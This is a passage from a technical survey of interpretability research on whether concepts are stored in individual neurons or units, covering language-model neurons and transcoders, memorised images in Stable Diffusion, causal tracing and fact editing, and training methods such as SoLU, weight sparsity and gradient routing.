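where *M*_none is the value with every neuron at its average. If *M* is 4 in the full model, 0 with no neurons kept and 3.8 with 200 kept, faithfulness is 0.95. A second score, completeness, uses the same formula but fixes the selected neurons and keeps the rest. It should be close to 0, because otherwise the remaining neurons can still do the task.

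About 100 neurons were enough to control the verb, and about 200 gave nearly perfect values on both scores. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons. The counts of 100 and 200 include a neuron twice if it appears at two positions in a sentence, so the number of distinct neurons may be smaller.

Sets of neurons were about as small and as faithful as sets of sparse-autoencoder features. With Integrated Gradients, the neurons had still done somewhat worse, so part of their earlier disadvantage came from the ranking method. Two Gemma 2 models gave similar results. But all four sentence types followed fixed templates, and the tests used only 40 pairs of each type.

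Sparse autoencoders can also find grammatical number. In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) removed features for plural nouns from a small model, Pythia-70M, which then produced singular verbs instead of plural ones. Features for the singular had less effect. The model may mark only the plural and use the singular as the default. If so, there is no reason to expect matching neurons for both.

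Arora and colleagues also studied two-step questions, such as naming the capital of the state that contains Dallas. From 257 high-scoring neurons, they chose 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the strength of one "say a capital" neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most of the 50 questions.

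Some neurons did not match their group's label. The automatic description of one neuron in the "Dallas" group mainly mentioned Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group was described as responding to words ending in "un". The group names therefore describe the neurons' role in answering this question, not everything they respond to.

### Inside the MLP and after it

Arora and colleagues say that earlier studies of circuits often tested the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, when they should have tested the activations of the neurons inside the MLP. Sets of output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than sets of neurons to perform as well.

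The activation function makes the neurons' axes privileged, but the MLP's output, *W*_down*h*, is a weighted sum with no activation function after it. A single active neuron adds a multiple of one column of *W*_down to the residual stream, and that column generally has nonzero entries in all 4,096 of the stream's coordinates. A concept with its own neuron in the MLP therefore corresponds to a direction in the residual stream rather than a single coordinate. Each coordinate of the stream also combines contributions from the 14,336 neurons in each earlier layer.

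Results on residual-stream coordinates are therefore weak evidence about MLP neurons, although papers call both "neurons". In *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, for example, Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2025) studied coordinates of the vectors that pass between layers. For each class of text, they selected the 30 per cent of coordinates with the highest activations. In GPT-2, the sets for positive and negative film reviews overlapped by more than 60 per cent. The researchers concluded that these coordinates are polysemantic, but a coordinate that is large for every text, like the outliers in the residual stream, would also appear in both sets.

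The study also found that a coordinate's activations for different classes often formed separate bell-shaped distributions. Changing a coordinate only when its value fell in the range for one class disturbed the other classes up to 25 percentage points less than removing the coordinate altogether. A coordinate can therefore carry information about several classes at different activation levels.

### Neurons inside learned dictionaries

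A transcoder for a language model predicts an MLP's output from its input, using a few features from a large dictionary. Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines when it is active, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the predicted output.

A neuron in a Llama-style MLP can be described in the same way. When *g* is large and positive, SiLU(*g*) is close to *g*, so

*h* ≈ *gu* = [(*g* + *u*)² − (*g* − *u*)²]/4.

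Large positive activations therefore depend mainly on the sum of the two readings, and large negative ones on their difference. Each neuron reads from one direction for each sign of its activation and writes to the direction given by its column of *W*_down. Shabalin and Piotrowski call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine above about 0.6 or 0.7 with the same neuron's directions. Matches this close are very unlikely to occur by chance.

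One study examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. In the late layers of four Gemma models, with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features made up between 5.9 and 37.1 per cent of the dictionary. But they were active far more often than other features, accounting for 57.9 per cent of all feature activations in the smallest model and 82.8 per cent in the largest. Neuron features were much rarer in early layers.

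Neuron features were also more reproducible. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders on one layer of Gemma 3 4B from different random starting weights. When the transcoders had about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the second transcoder, including 7,600 neuron features. When they had a million, only 22,000 recurred, including 10,500 neuron features. In one of the two training methods, many of the other features had barely moved from their random starting directions, so their exact directions are partly due to chance.

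These results do not show that each neuron represents a concept. A transcoder is trained to reproduce an MLP's output, which the MLP computes from its neurons, so copying a frequently active neuron is an easy way to reduce the error. Copying it would reduce the error even if the neuron responded to several unrelated concepts.

Some transcoder features also matched concepts that no single neuron matched. For the two-word phrases, 75.6 per cent of the selected transcoder features responded most strongly to text containing the phrase, compared with almost none of the neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translated the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons were active, while transcoder features that combined two to four neurons responded specifically to red. Shabalin and Piotrowski acknowledge that it is uncertain whether the model itself uses such combinations as units.

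Their figures are not directly comparable with the 82 per cent of features in Claude 3 Sonnet that had no closely matching neuron, because the two studies counted different things. In the Gemma models, too, most features in the dictionary did not match a neuron; matching features are a majority only when frequently active features are given more weight. Templeton and colleagues also used the residual stream, where a feature can combine the output of many layers, and they correlated activations rather than comparing weights. In Gemma 3 4B, a neuron feature was typically active only about a third as often as its neuron, and the neuron's additional activity would lower the correlation even if the two had similar directions.

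### Searching for groups without choosing a task

Arora and colleagues chose their tasks in advance, whereas Shilov and colleagues searched 10 million ordinary prompts for groups of neurons that work together. For each prompt, they ranked Llama-3.1-8B's neurons by their estimated effect on the most likely next token and recorded the top five in each layer. They linked neurons that appeared together much more often than their individual frequencies would predict, then used an algorithm to divide the resulting network of links into groups of up to 128 neurons.

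They then tested the groups on another 10 million prompts with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is 0 if an intervention leaves the next-token probabilities unchanged. A group explained the contribution of a set of layers if:

- switching off the group raised the divergence to at least 0.7;
- switching off all the MLP neurons in those layers, apart from a few that are active for almost every prompt, also raised it to at least 0.7;
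- keeping the group and those few neurons while switching off the rest left it at 0.2 or less.

For 10.3 per cent of the prompts, some group passed all three tests in at least one layer, compared with 3 per cent for shuffled groups. The share fell to 3.3 per cent when a single group had to explain at least 12 layers at once. These are partial explanations, because the attention blocks and all other layers kept working normally. The true shares could be higher, since the search could miss groups and examined only the last token of each prompt.

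Most groups had modest functions. A language model sorted the groups into categories, and its labels may be inaccurate. Common phrases such as "each other" accounted for 42.3 per cent of the groups, and suppressing particular tokens accounted for 19.5 per cent. Grammar accounted for 2.9 per cent of the groups but 15.3 per cent of the prompts that the classified groups explained. Shilov and colleagues speculate that small dedicated groups are worthwhile for frequent computations that need precise answers, but they did not test this.

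After "an", a group of six neurons in six layers promotes words that begin with a vowel. Switching off all six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four almost always active neurons, out of the 86,016 MLP neurons in those layers, gave a median of 0.053. The six are partly interchangeable. Keeping only the one in layer 14 preserved most of the effect, but removing only that one changed almost nothing. The concept therefore corresponds to several neurons, which the energy theorems of Whittington and colleagues also allow.

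### Few neurons for a task, many concepts for a neuron

A small set of neurons can control a task even if every neuron in it is polysemantic. Suppose a plural subject adds 2 to a neuron's activation and text about baseball adds 3. If two sentences differ only in grammatical number, the neuron's activation differs by 2 between them, whether or not both mention baseball. Because the response to baseball cancels, the ranking used by Arora and colleagues treats this neuron the same as one that responds only to plurals. Their count of the neurons a task needs therefore doesn't measure how many concepts each neuron responds to.

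The neurons a task relies on can also change from one example to the next. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared six tasks, including addition and science questions, in five models. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the top-ranked 10 per cent of MLP neurons. Neurons selected in at least half of a task's examples made up a median of only 3.9 or 4.5 per cent of each example's set, depending on the ranking method. Switching off a task's shared neurons still harmed that task far more than switching off another task's shared neurons. The sentences about agreement probably gave more consistent results because they followed fixed templates.

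How well a neuron matches a concept also depends on which activations researchers examine. When Shabalin and Piotrowski used only the strongest activations, neurons in Gemma 3 4B scored about as well as transcoder features on an automatic test of whether their examples share a recognisable pattern. The neurons did noticeably worse when the examples came from the whole range of activations. A neuron can therefore look monosemantic in its top 20 examples but polysemantic in a sample of all the texts that activate it.

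A group may match a concept better than any of its members. Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full "an" group passed the tests, 99.7 per cent ended in the article "an". Zhang and colleagues' geometric example shows how this can happen: two neurons are each active for something else, but they are active together only for the concept. However, the 99.7 per cent figure covers only prompts on which the group determines the prediction. The six neurons may also be active elsewhere as parts of other groups, which would be hard to detect with this method because each run of the algorithm assigned every neuron to a single group.

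## If switching off a unit removes something, was it stored there?

When Bau and colleagues switched off tree units in a church generator, the trees disappeared. It is tempting to conclude that the generator stored trees in those units. But the trees would also disappear if the units only passed a signal to the place where the information was stored. Suppose that a network outputs

(*g*₁ + *g*₂)*p*,

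where *p* is a picture held in the weights of the last layer, and *g*₁ and *g*₂ are two units. The usual caption sets *g*₁ to 1 and *g*₂ to 0. Switching off the first unit leaves a blank output, although that unit holds nothing of the picture. An input that sets *g*₂ to 1 brings the whole picture back.

Researchers have examined this distinction most closely in diffusion models that copy their training data. For some captions, the text-to-image model Stable Diffusion 1.4 produces almost the same training picture whatever noise it starts from. Researchers know of 500 such captions, all from LAION, a dataset of captioned pictures from the web. The model copies the whole picture for 112 of them (verbatim memorisation). For the other 388, it copies only part, such as the background, and varies the details (template memorisation).

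### Neurons that set off a copy

In *Finding NeMo*, Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues (2024) looked for the neurons responsible for each copied training image. They searched the value layers of cross-attention, which multiply the text embedding (the vectors that represent the prompt) by a matrix. Based on earlier tests, they limited the search to seven of these layers, in the shrinking half and the middle of the U-Net.

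To measure copying quickly, Hintersdorf and colleagues' method, NeMo, runs one denoising step for each of several random seeds and subtracts the starting noise from the noise the model predicts. These differences are much more alike across seeds for memorised captions than for ordinary ones. They counted a caption as memorised if the similarity exceeded 0.428, one standard deviation above the average for 50,000 ordinary captions.

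NeMo searches in two stages. It first switches off every neuron whose activation is more than 5 standard deviations from its average for ordinary captions. If the similarity is still too high, it lowers this limit by 0.25, adds the most active neurons in each layer, and repeats until the similarity falls below the threshold of 0.428. In the second stage, it switches the neurons back on, first a layer at a time and then one by one. Only neurons whose return pushes the similarity above the threshold stay on the list.

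For verbatim copies, the median list had four neurons. One neuron was enough for 28 captions, and five or fewer were enough for two thirds of the captions. Switching off the listed neurons reduced the median similarity to the training picture from 0.83 to 0.09, while switching off the same number of random neurons in the same layers reduced it only to 0.80. Template copies needed a median of 21 neurons, and about a third of them needed 50 or more.

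The random control shows that these neurons matter for these captions. The lists are short partly because the second stage discards every neuron the method can do without. Some of the neurons also do not seem to store individual pictures. Two neurons in the first layer, one associated with people and the other with podcast covers, accounted for 17 per cent of the verbatim captions. Hintersdorf and colleagues noted that the neurons trigger the copying and that other parts of the network carry it out.

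### Weights that many copies share

Chavhan, Bohdal and colleagues (2024), in *Memorized Images in Diffusion Models share a Subspace that can be Located*, searched for individual weights instead, in the feed-forward layers of Stable Diffusion 1.5. They adapted Wanda, a method for pruning language models (setting some of their weights to zero). It scores the weight from input *j* to output *i* as

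*S_ij* = |*W_ij*| × ‖*h_j*‖,

where *h_j* lists the activations of input *j* over a group of memorised captions. A weight of 0.5 whose input has length 4 scores 2, twice as much as a weight of 1 whose input has length 1. For each output, Chavhan and colleagues took the top 1 per cent of weights and kept those that scored higher for the memorised captions than for an empty prompt. They combined the selections from the first few denoising steps and set those weights to zero.

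They repeated this with ten groups of ten captions. The selected weights overlapped heavily between groups, and pruning the weights selected for any one group also reduced copying for captions outside that group. In another test, they fine-tuned the model on data in which 100 pictures each appeared 50 times. An extraction attack, which generates many samples per caption and looks for near-duplicates, recovered eight of the 100 pictures before pruning and none afterwards. They concluded that memorised pictures share a small and possibly unique subspace of the model.

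The selection method could explain the overlap. It compares each memorised caption with an empty prompt, so it could also select weights that matter for any caption. The score also includes the size of the weight, which is the same for every caption, so large weights are likely to be selected for many captions. Comparing the memorised captions with ordinary ones would have been more informative.

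### Bringing the pictures back

Both groups tested their pruned models with captions. *Finding Dori* (Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether other inputs could still produce the pictures. Hintersdorf also led the NeMo study, so this was partly a test of his own method.

They left the pruned weights alone and changed only the text embedding *y*. Starting from the embedding of the original caption, they repeatedly added noise ε to the memorised picture, measured how badly the model predicted that noise, and adjusted *y* to reduce the error:

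*y* ← *y* − η∇_*y* ‖ε − ε_θ(*x_t*, *t*, *y*)‖².

Here *x_t* is the noisy picture at step *t*, ε_θ is the model's prediction and η is the step size. Each of the 50 adjustments used fresh noise and random denoising steps, so that the final embedding would work from any starting noise. Ten pictures were then generated, and the original counted as reproduced if at least one had a similarity to it above 0.7, as measured by a network trained to detect copies.

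For the verbatim pictures, the unpruned model reproduced 0.98 of the originals from their captions. After pruning, the share was 0.20 for NeMo and 0.00 for the weight method. With the new embeddings, it rose to 0.99 for NeMo and 0.72 for the weight method. On Stable Diffusion 2.0, which had only 32 confirmed memorised pictures, the new embeddings raised the share from 0.06 to 1.00 for NeMo and from 0.00 to 0.53 for the weight method.

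One objection is that a search like this could make the model produce any picture. The embedding has 59,136 numbers and the model's compressed version of a picture has only 16,384, so the embedding has room to describe a picture in full. Kowalczuk and colleagues found that the search can do this if it runs long enough. With 1,000 adjustments, they reproduced all 100 of the ordinary photographs they tried.

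They answer that memorised pictures return much sooner. The table gives the share of pictures reproduced after different numbers of adjustments. It comes from a more detailed set of results, which differs from the main figures by 0.01 or 0.02 at 50 adjustments.

| Adjustments | Memorised, after NeMo | Memorised, after the weight method | Not memorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
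| 1 | 0.73 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.18 | 0.00 |
| 25 | 0.94 | 0.49 | 0.00 |
| 50 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.02 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| 150 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.25 |

The limit of 50 is a judgement, but the gap is wide on either side of it. In another control, pictures that the model had generated from ordinary captions, and so could certainly draw, took about 200 adjustments. This makes it less likely that memorised pictures are simply easier for the model to draw.

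The result is decisive for NeMo, because a single small change to the input undid most of its effect. It is less clear for the weight method. The pictures returned more slowly after pruning, which may have removed part of the stored information or only made it harder to reach. The evidence is also weaker for template copies. After NeMo, the search reproduced 0.35 of their foregrounds, compared with 0.07 for pictures the model had not memorised.

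More pruning either failed to stop the model reproducing the pictures or made its images worse. Kowalczuk and colleagues ran NeMo five times, each time on the embeddings that still reproduced pictures after the previous round, and the next search still found embeddings that reproduced 0.99 of the pictures. Pruning 10 per cent of the feed-forward weights instead of 1 per cent reduced the share to 0.01, but worsened the Fréchet Inception Distance from 16.9 to 37.3.

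### Three tests of locality

Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that the pictures were never stored locally. They give three further pieces of evidence, each comparing many embeddings that produce the same memorised picture.

The first concerns where these embeddings lie. All 100 searches for one picture succeeded from random starting points, and the final embeddings were slightly further apart than the starting points. Searches that started from the captions of unrelated pictures gave a similar result. Many different embeddings can therefore call up the picture, but this does not show how many places store it, because in the formula (*g*₁ + *g*₂)*p* many inputs can also lead to a single store.

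In the second test, they held the starting noise fixed and compared the activations that the 100 embeddings cause in the first denoising step. These activations differed about as much as those for 100 captions of different memorised pictures. In the layers that NeMo searches, this result adds little to the first test. A value layer multiplies the embedding by a fixed matrix, so scattered embeddings will almost always give scattered activations. The similar results from the other layers of the U-Net are better evidence, although the picture may not have taken shape in the activations by the first step.

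The third test applied both selection methods to each embedding and measured how much each method's selections overlapped (intersection over union). For the weight method, the overlap was below 0.6 in most layers. For NeMo, it was about 0.6 in the first layer and above 0.8 in the others, but the measure counts two empty selections as a perfect match, and NeMo selected nothing in three of the seven layers. Selections for the same picture overlapped about as much as selections for different pictures, so neither method was identifying weights specific to one picture.

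An overlap below 0.6 can still be substantial, since two random selections of 1 per cent of the weights would overlap by only about 0.005. Chavhan and colleagues had found similar overlap between groups of captions and took it as a sign of a shared store, while Kowalczuk and colleagues took the imperfect agreement as a sign that there is no local store. Both findings fit a simpler explanation, that the methods mostly select parts of the network that help turn many kinds of text into pictures.

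Together, the experiments show that the pruned neurons or weights were not the only place these pictures were stored. They do not show that the pictures are spread over the whole network, because the detailed pruning tests covered only the layers that the two methods target. Kowalczuk and colleagues acknowledge that other parts of the network, such as self-attention or convolutional layers, could show signs of locality.

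Their own remedy does not settle the question either. They fine-tuned all the weights so that the embeddings they had found produced similar pictures instead of exact copies. A search of 50 adjustments then reproduced only 2% of the originals, with no loss of general image quality. But changing every weight would erase an image whether it was stored locally or across the network. The removal was also incomplete, since a search of 100 adjustments from random starting points reproduced 29% of the originals.

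### One picture or a general concept

Kowalczuk and colleagues distinguish between removing a memorised picture and removing a concept. A model should still be able to draw cars after losing one copyrighted photograph of a car, but not after losing the concept of a car. Their results concern memorised pictures, and there are good reasons not to extend them to concepts.

The search worked by reducing the error on one particular image, and success meant a near-exact copy, but a concept such as "tree" has no single target picture. To test a concept in the same way, an experimenter would have to search for inputs that produce any tree, and compare the effort with that for an object the model had never learned. Memorised pictures and concepts may also be stored differently. A memorised picture is an exception that the model has to reproduce in detail, while a concept draws on what thousands of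 pictures have in common, so a single unit could be useful for all of them.

The experiments applied two concept-removal methods, ESD and Concept Ablation, to memorised pictures. After the search, the models still reproduced 98% and 97% of the pictures. This shows that the methods are poor at removing individual pictures, which is not their purpose, but it does not show how well they remove nudity or a painter's style.

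The effects of heavy pruning suggest that memorised pictures and concepts share weights. Removing 10 per cent of the feed-forward weights also made the model follow paraphrases of the memorised captions less faithfully, and the quality of the pictures it made from those paraphrases fell sharply. But pruning this heavily harmed ordinary pictures too, so the result does not show how much memorised pictures and concepts overlap.

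The lesson about testing does apply to concepts. Lei and Yao's suppression of nudity, for example, worked for the prompts they tested, but the model may still be able to produce nudity from other inputs.

### Facts in language models

A similar dispute concerns facts such as the location of the Space Needle. In 2022, Meng and others introduced causal tracing to find where a language model carries a fact. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, describe the procedure with the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of". The model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. Adding random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" reduces it to 0.001. The experimenter then runs the noisy prompt again, but replaces the activations at one token and a few neighbouring layers with those from the clean run. The tracing effect is the share of the lost probability that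 returns:

(*P*_restored − *P*_noisy) / (*P*_clean − *P*_noisy).

For example, if the probability rises to 0.462, the effect is 0.5. Unlike ablation, tracing tests whether restoring an activation is enough to recover the answer.

The average effect of the MLP layers was largest in the early to middle part of the network, at the last token of the subject. Meng and others therefore designed ROME, which inserts a new fact by changing the output matrix of one such MLP. ROME works well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in these layers.

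Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 individual facts that the language model GPT-J reproduced correctly. They used ROME to replace each fact with a false one at nine different layers, and compared the success of each edit with the tracing effect for that fact at the same layer. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, the correlation was −0.13, and in most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

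This result is partly due to how well ROME works. Its average success was 99 per cent at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other tasks, including erasing a fact instead of replacing it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained less of the variance, 58.5 per cent on average, and tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. It added the most on an artificial task that used the same noisy prompts as tracing.

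They suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do". Because layers add to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what others have contributed. A successful edit at layer 6 therefore shows that layer 6 can control the answer, but not that the original fact was stored there. For many of the 652 facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that researchers usually edit.

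Results from later studies are mixed. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) reports that the traced layer can depend on the wording. Three phrasings of the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris gave layers 16, 12 and 20. These are a few examples rather than a systematic test, but they resemble the finding that different embeddings for one picture lead to different weights being selected.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies models that fill in hidden words over several steps instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the correlation across layers between tracing results and editing success was 0.98. In Dream, it was only 0.33, because edits worked over a much wider range of layers than tracing indicated. Switching off MLPs ranked the layers in nearly the same order as tracing in both models, so ablation would have been no better a guide to editing in Dream.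 The high correlation in LLaDA does not contradict Hase and colleagues, because it compares whole layers, whereas they asked whether tracing an individual fact helps to choose the layer to edit for that fact.

Localisation can still be useful in practice. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) studies how to remove knowledge of particular people from models that handle both images and text. It combines causal tracing with two other tests, one of which transplants weights between models, and reports that the MLP layers these tests identified were important for removing the chosen identities selectively. It treats being involved in an answer and storing information that can be edited as separate properties that need separate tests.

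### What an ablation can establish

A successful ablation with a random control shows that, for the inputs tested, the network's usual route to an output runs through the unit. This causal finding is often what a developer needs. If people can only type captions into a model, blocking the usual route prevents most copying, and Kowalczuk and colleagues accept that pruning is a useful first layer of protection. Their search needs full access to the weights, so the difference between blocking a route and erasing stored content matters most for models that anyone can download.

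To claim that a unit is the only store, researchers also have to show that no other input easily brings the content back after the unit is switched off. They should run the same search for content the network never learned, because a long enough search can find an input that produces almost anything. Another test is to copy a few weights into a network that lacks the content. If the content then appears, those weights probably hold some of it, although the second network may already have contained most of what was needed.

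By this standard, the tree units in the church generator lie on the usual route from random inputs to trees. Bau and colleagues did not search for unusual inputs that would bring the trees back after the ablation, so their experiment does not show whether the generator could still produce trees by another route.

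## Can training be arranged so that concepts settle in separate units?

Most of the evidence on localisation comes from networks trained only to produce good pictures or good predictions. A stronger way to test a theory is to change the proposed cause and train a new network. If activation functions align concepts with the neuron axes, a function that favours this alignment more strongly should produce more neurons with a single concept. If concepts share neurons because there are too few neurons, a wider layer should reduce the sharing. A researcher can also train a network to represent a concept in a chosen unit. Success shows that training can localise the concept, but does not explain why other networks do so without such training.

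### Making neurons compete

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in the MLPs of transformer language models. The usual function, GELU, is roughly *x*σ(1.7*x*), where *x* is a neuron's input and σ lies between 0 and 1. It treats each neuron separately. The softmax linear unit (SoLU) replaces σ with a softmax over the whole layer:

SoLU(*x*)_*i* = *x_i* exp(*x_i*) / Σ_*j* exp(*x_j*).

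With SoLU, each neuron's output depends on how its input compares with the others. In a layer of four neurons, the inputs (4, 0, 0, 0) become about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). The inputs (2, 2, 2, 2) also have length 4 as a vector, but they become (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), which has length 1. A concept in one neuron therefore keeps almost all of its strength, while the same concept spread evenly over four loses three quarters. Strong inputs also suppress weak ones, so (4, 1, 4, 1) becomes about (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02). SoLU strengthens the preference for the axes that Bird's rotation-symmetric function removed. It should also discourage superposition, because features that share neurons are often spread over several of them.

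Models that used SoLU alone predicted text only about as well as ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. With a LayerNorm added straight after SoLU, models from 10 million to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size.

To measure localisation, members of the team judged 60 neurons from each model without knowing which model each neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron, reading about 20 passages that strongly activated it, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80 per cent of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, SoLU raised the interpretable share from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the share was 33 per cent without SoLU and 42 per cent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance in samples of 60. A 16-layer model with the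 extra LayerNorm but no SoLU scored about halfway between the standard and SoLU models, so SoLU explains only part of the gain.

The LayerNorm that restored performance may also have brought back features spread over many neurons. It divides a vector by its standard deviation, so it enlarges a vector that SoLU has shrunk. Elhage and colleagues suspect that such features survive as small activations and have a large effect when no strong single-neuron feature is present. One of them examined a neuron that responded to "left" and "right", especially for parts of the body, and sorted about 1,000 examples by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated examples were much more common after the LayerNorm than before it. This was an informal test of a single neuron, and the person sorting the examples knew which were which.

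The team also later lost confidence in its measure, because the measure covered only the strongest activations. The experiment is good evidence that an activation function can align some features with neurons, but weaker evidence for superposition. Performance fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out features and recovered when LayerNorm could enlarge them again, as the superposition theory predicts. But LayerNorm also corrects the scale of the activations, which can make training easier and was the original reason for adding it.

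### Making connections scarce

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues instead limited the number of connections between units. Unlike ordinary weight decay, this limit depends on the axes, because rotating a mostly zero matrix usually fills it with nonzero numbers. Suppose one neuron writes a concept to the residual stream and ten others read it. This takes 11 nonzero weights if the concept has its own coordinate, but 44 if it is spread over four.

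Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained GPT-2-style models on Python code. After each step of AdamW, a version of Adam with weight decay, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models started out dense, and the number of weights they kept usually fell steadily over the first half of training. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. The optimiser still computed updates for every weight, so a zeroed weight could become non-zero again if a later update made it large enough. The team also kept only the largest quarter of the activations at many points in the network.

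Their measure was the size of a task's circuit, the part of the network that is enough to do the task. They wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two continuations, such as closing a string with a single or double quotation mark. The nodes of a circuit are neurons, attention channels, and the residual-stream coordinates that a layer reads or writes. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node, with a penalty on the number left on. Nodes that were off stayed at their average activation. The circuit had to reach a loss of 0.15, or about 86 per cent probability for the correct answer. Its size is the number of nonzero weights connecting the nodes left on.

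Circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code about equally well. This ratio probably exaggerates the difference in the number of units, because it counts connections and almost every weight in a dense model is nonzero. If ten coordinates feed ten neurons, a dense circuit has 100 connections, while a sparse one with the same 20 nodes might have only 20. Removing only a circuit's nodes from the sparse model severely damaged its performance on the circuit's task.

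Individual circuits are more direct evidence that concepts have their own units. In the circuit for closing strings, one neuron in the first MLP is positive for both kinds of opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. An attention head in layer 10 uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has 12 nodes and nine connections. However, its two neurons and two attention channels have 41 connections in all, including those outside the circuit, so they could also contribute to other computations. Gao and colleagues checked the nodes on the full range of training text and found that some kept exactly the same meaning and others did not.

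Another circuit represents a list's nesting depth by the size of a single residual-stream coordinate. An attention head computes this value by averaging over the preceding text, so Gao and colleagues predicted that a very long list would dilute it. The complete model did fail to close long nested lists correctly, as did dense models of similar ability. This correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence for the interpretation than a plausible label would be.

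In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were spread over several nodes that also had other roles, though much less than in dense models. Gao and colleagues suggest that a little superposition may always be useful, or that their layers were too narrow. The layers had thousands of coordinates, while the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders can have millions of features. Widening the models without adding nonzero weights improved their predictions and made their circuits smaller. This agrees with the theory that concepts share units when a model has too few units for them. But widening also leaves each unit with fewer connections, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more units from the effect of sparser connections.

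Making a model of fixed width sparser gives smaller circuits but worse predictions. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run, partly because graphics processors work best on dense blocks of numbers. Gao and colleagues also found it difficult to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable.

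In a preliminary experiment, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate between the two sets of activations. Changing one coordinate of the sparse model corresponds to adding a multiple of a fixed vector to the dense model's activations. When they changed the coordinate for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A concept can therefore have its own unit in one network and a direction across many units in another, even when the two networks do similar work. The method worked less well on the only other task they describe.

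*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of circuits. It reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in such models have an interpretable role of their own, which is not true of dense models. This does not imply one concept per neuron, since a neuron's interpretable connections can each concern a different concept.

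### Limiting how many neurons are active

Sparse weights limit what a neuron is connected to, but a layer can also limit how many neurons are active at once. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) trains small language models with five layers, in which each MLP computes

*V*_out TopK(ReLU(*V*_in*x*)).

*V*_in and *V*_out are weight matrices. TopK keeps the *K* largest activations and sets the rest to zero, so the output is a weighted sum of at most *K* columns of *V*_out. The residual stream has 256 coordinates, and the MLPs have between 1 and 64 times as many neurons. The project trained five models at each of seven widths, 35 in all. Four of the five had *K* equal to 8, 16, 32 and 64, and the fifth had no limit. Every 1,000 training steps, any neuron that is active on fewer than five tokens in a million gets new random weights.

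This grid varies the number of neurons independently of *K*, the number active at once, which the weight-sparse experiments could not do. A small *K* discourages spreading a concept over many neurons. If *K* is 8, a concept that needs four neurons uses half of those that can be active. But, like an energy penalty, the limit does not discourage using one neuron for two concepts that never occur together. Additional neurons give those concepts room to separate.

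Both restrictions reduce accuracy. The loss falls steadily as the layer gets wider and as a larger share of its neurons is active. Very wide layers with a small *K* also have many dead neurons, which are hardly ever active despite the regular replacements. Layers up to 16 times as wide as the residual stream have few dead neurons. Loss and the number of dead neurons alone do not show how well the remaining neurons match concepts, so the limit's effect on localisation needs a separate test.

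Shabalin and Piotrowski applied a similar limit to already trained models. In Gemma 3 4B, keeping only the strongest activations made the MLP's output less accurate than a constant average. After they trained a linear map to correct the output, the model's predictions were closer to the original than with a transcoder, although the MLP's output was still less accurate. This suggests that ordinary training already concentrates much of the information needed for prediction in the strongest activations. But they trained the map partly to match the original predictions, which may have given the neurons an advantage.

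They also report results for Gemma 4 26B-A4B, a large mixture-of-experts model, which divides most of its MLP neurons into groups and uses only some groups for each token. It has about 92,000 MLP neurons per layer but uses fewer than 8,000 at a time. For 20.1 per cent of the two-word phrases in their test, they found a neuron that responded most strongly to text containing the phrase. They consider this far more than any model that uses all its neurons for every token could achieve. The theory of limited room predicts this result, and the model's developers built it for performance, not interpretability. But mixtures of experts differ from other models in more than their number of neurons, so the result does not isolate the effect of extra neurons.

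### Choosing which data update which weights

Gradient routing lets researchers choose the location of a concept directly. Training normally sends the gradient of the loss backwards through the whole network. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient Routing*, multiply it at selected units by a mask that depends on the training example. If *h* is a unit's activation and *m* is its mask, the unit outputs

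*mh* + (1 − *m*) stop(*h*),

where stop(*h*) has the same value as *h* but blocks the gradient. The output always equals *h*, so the model's prediction for the example does not change. If *m* is 0, however, the example cannot update any earlier weights through that unit.

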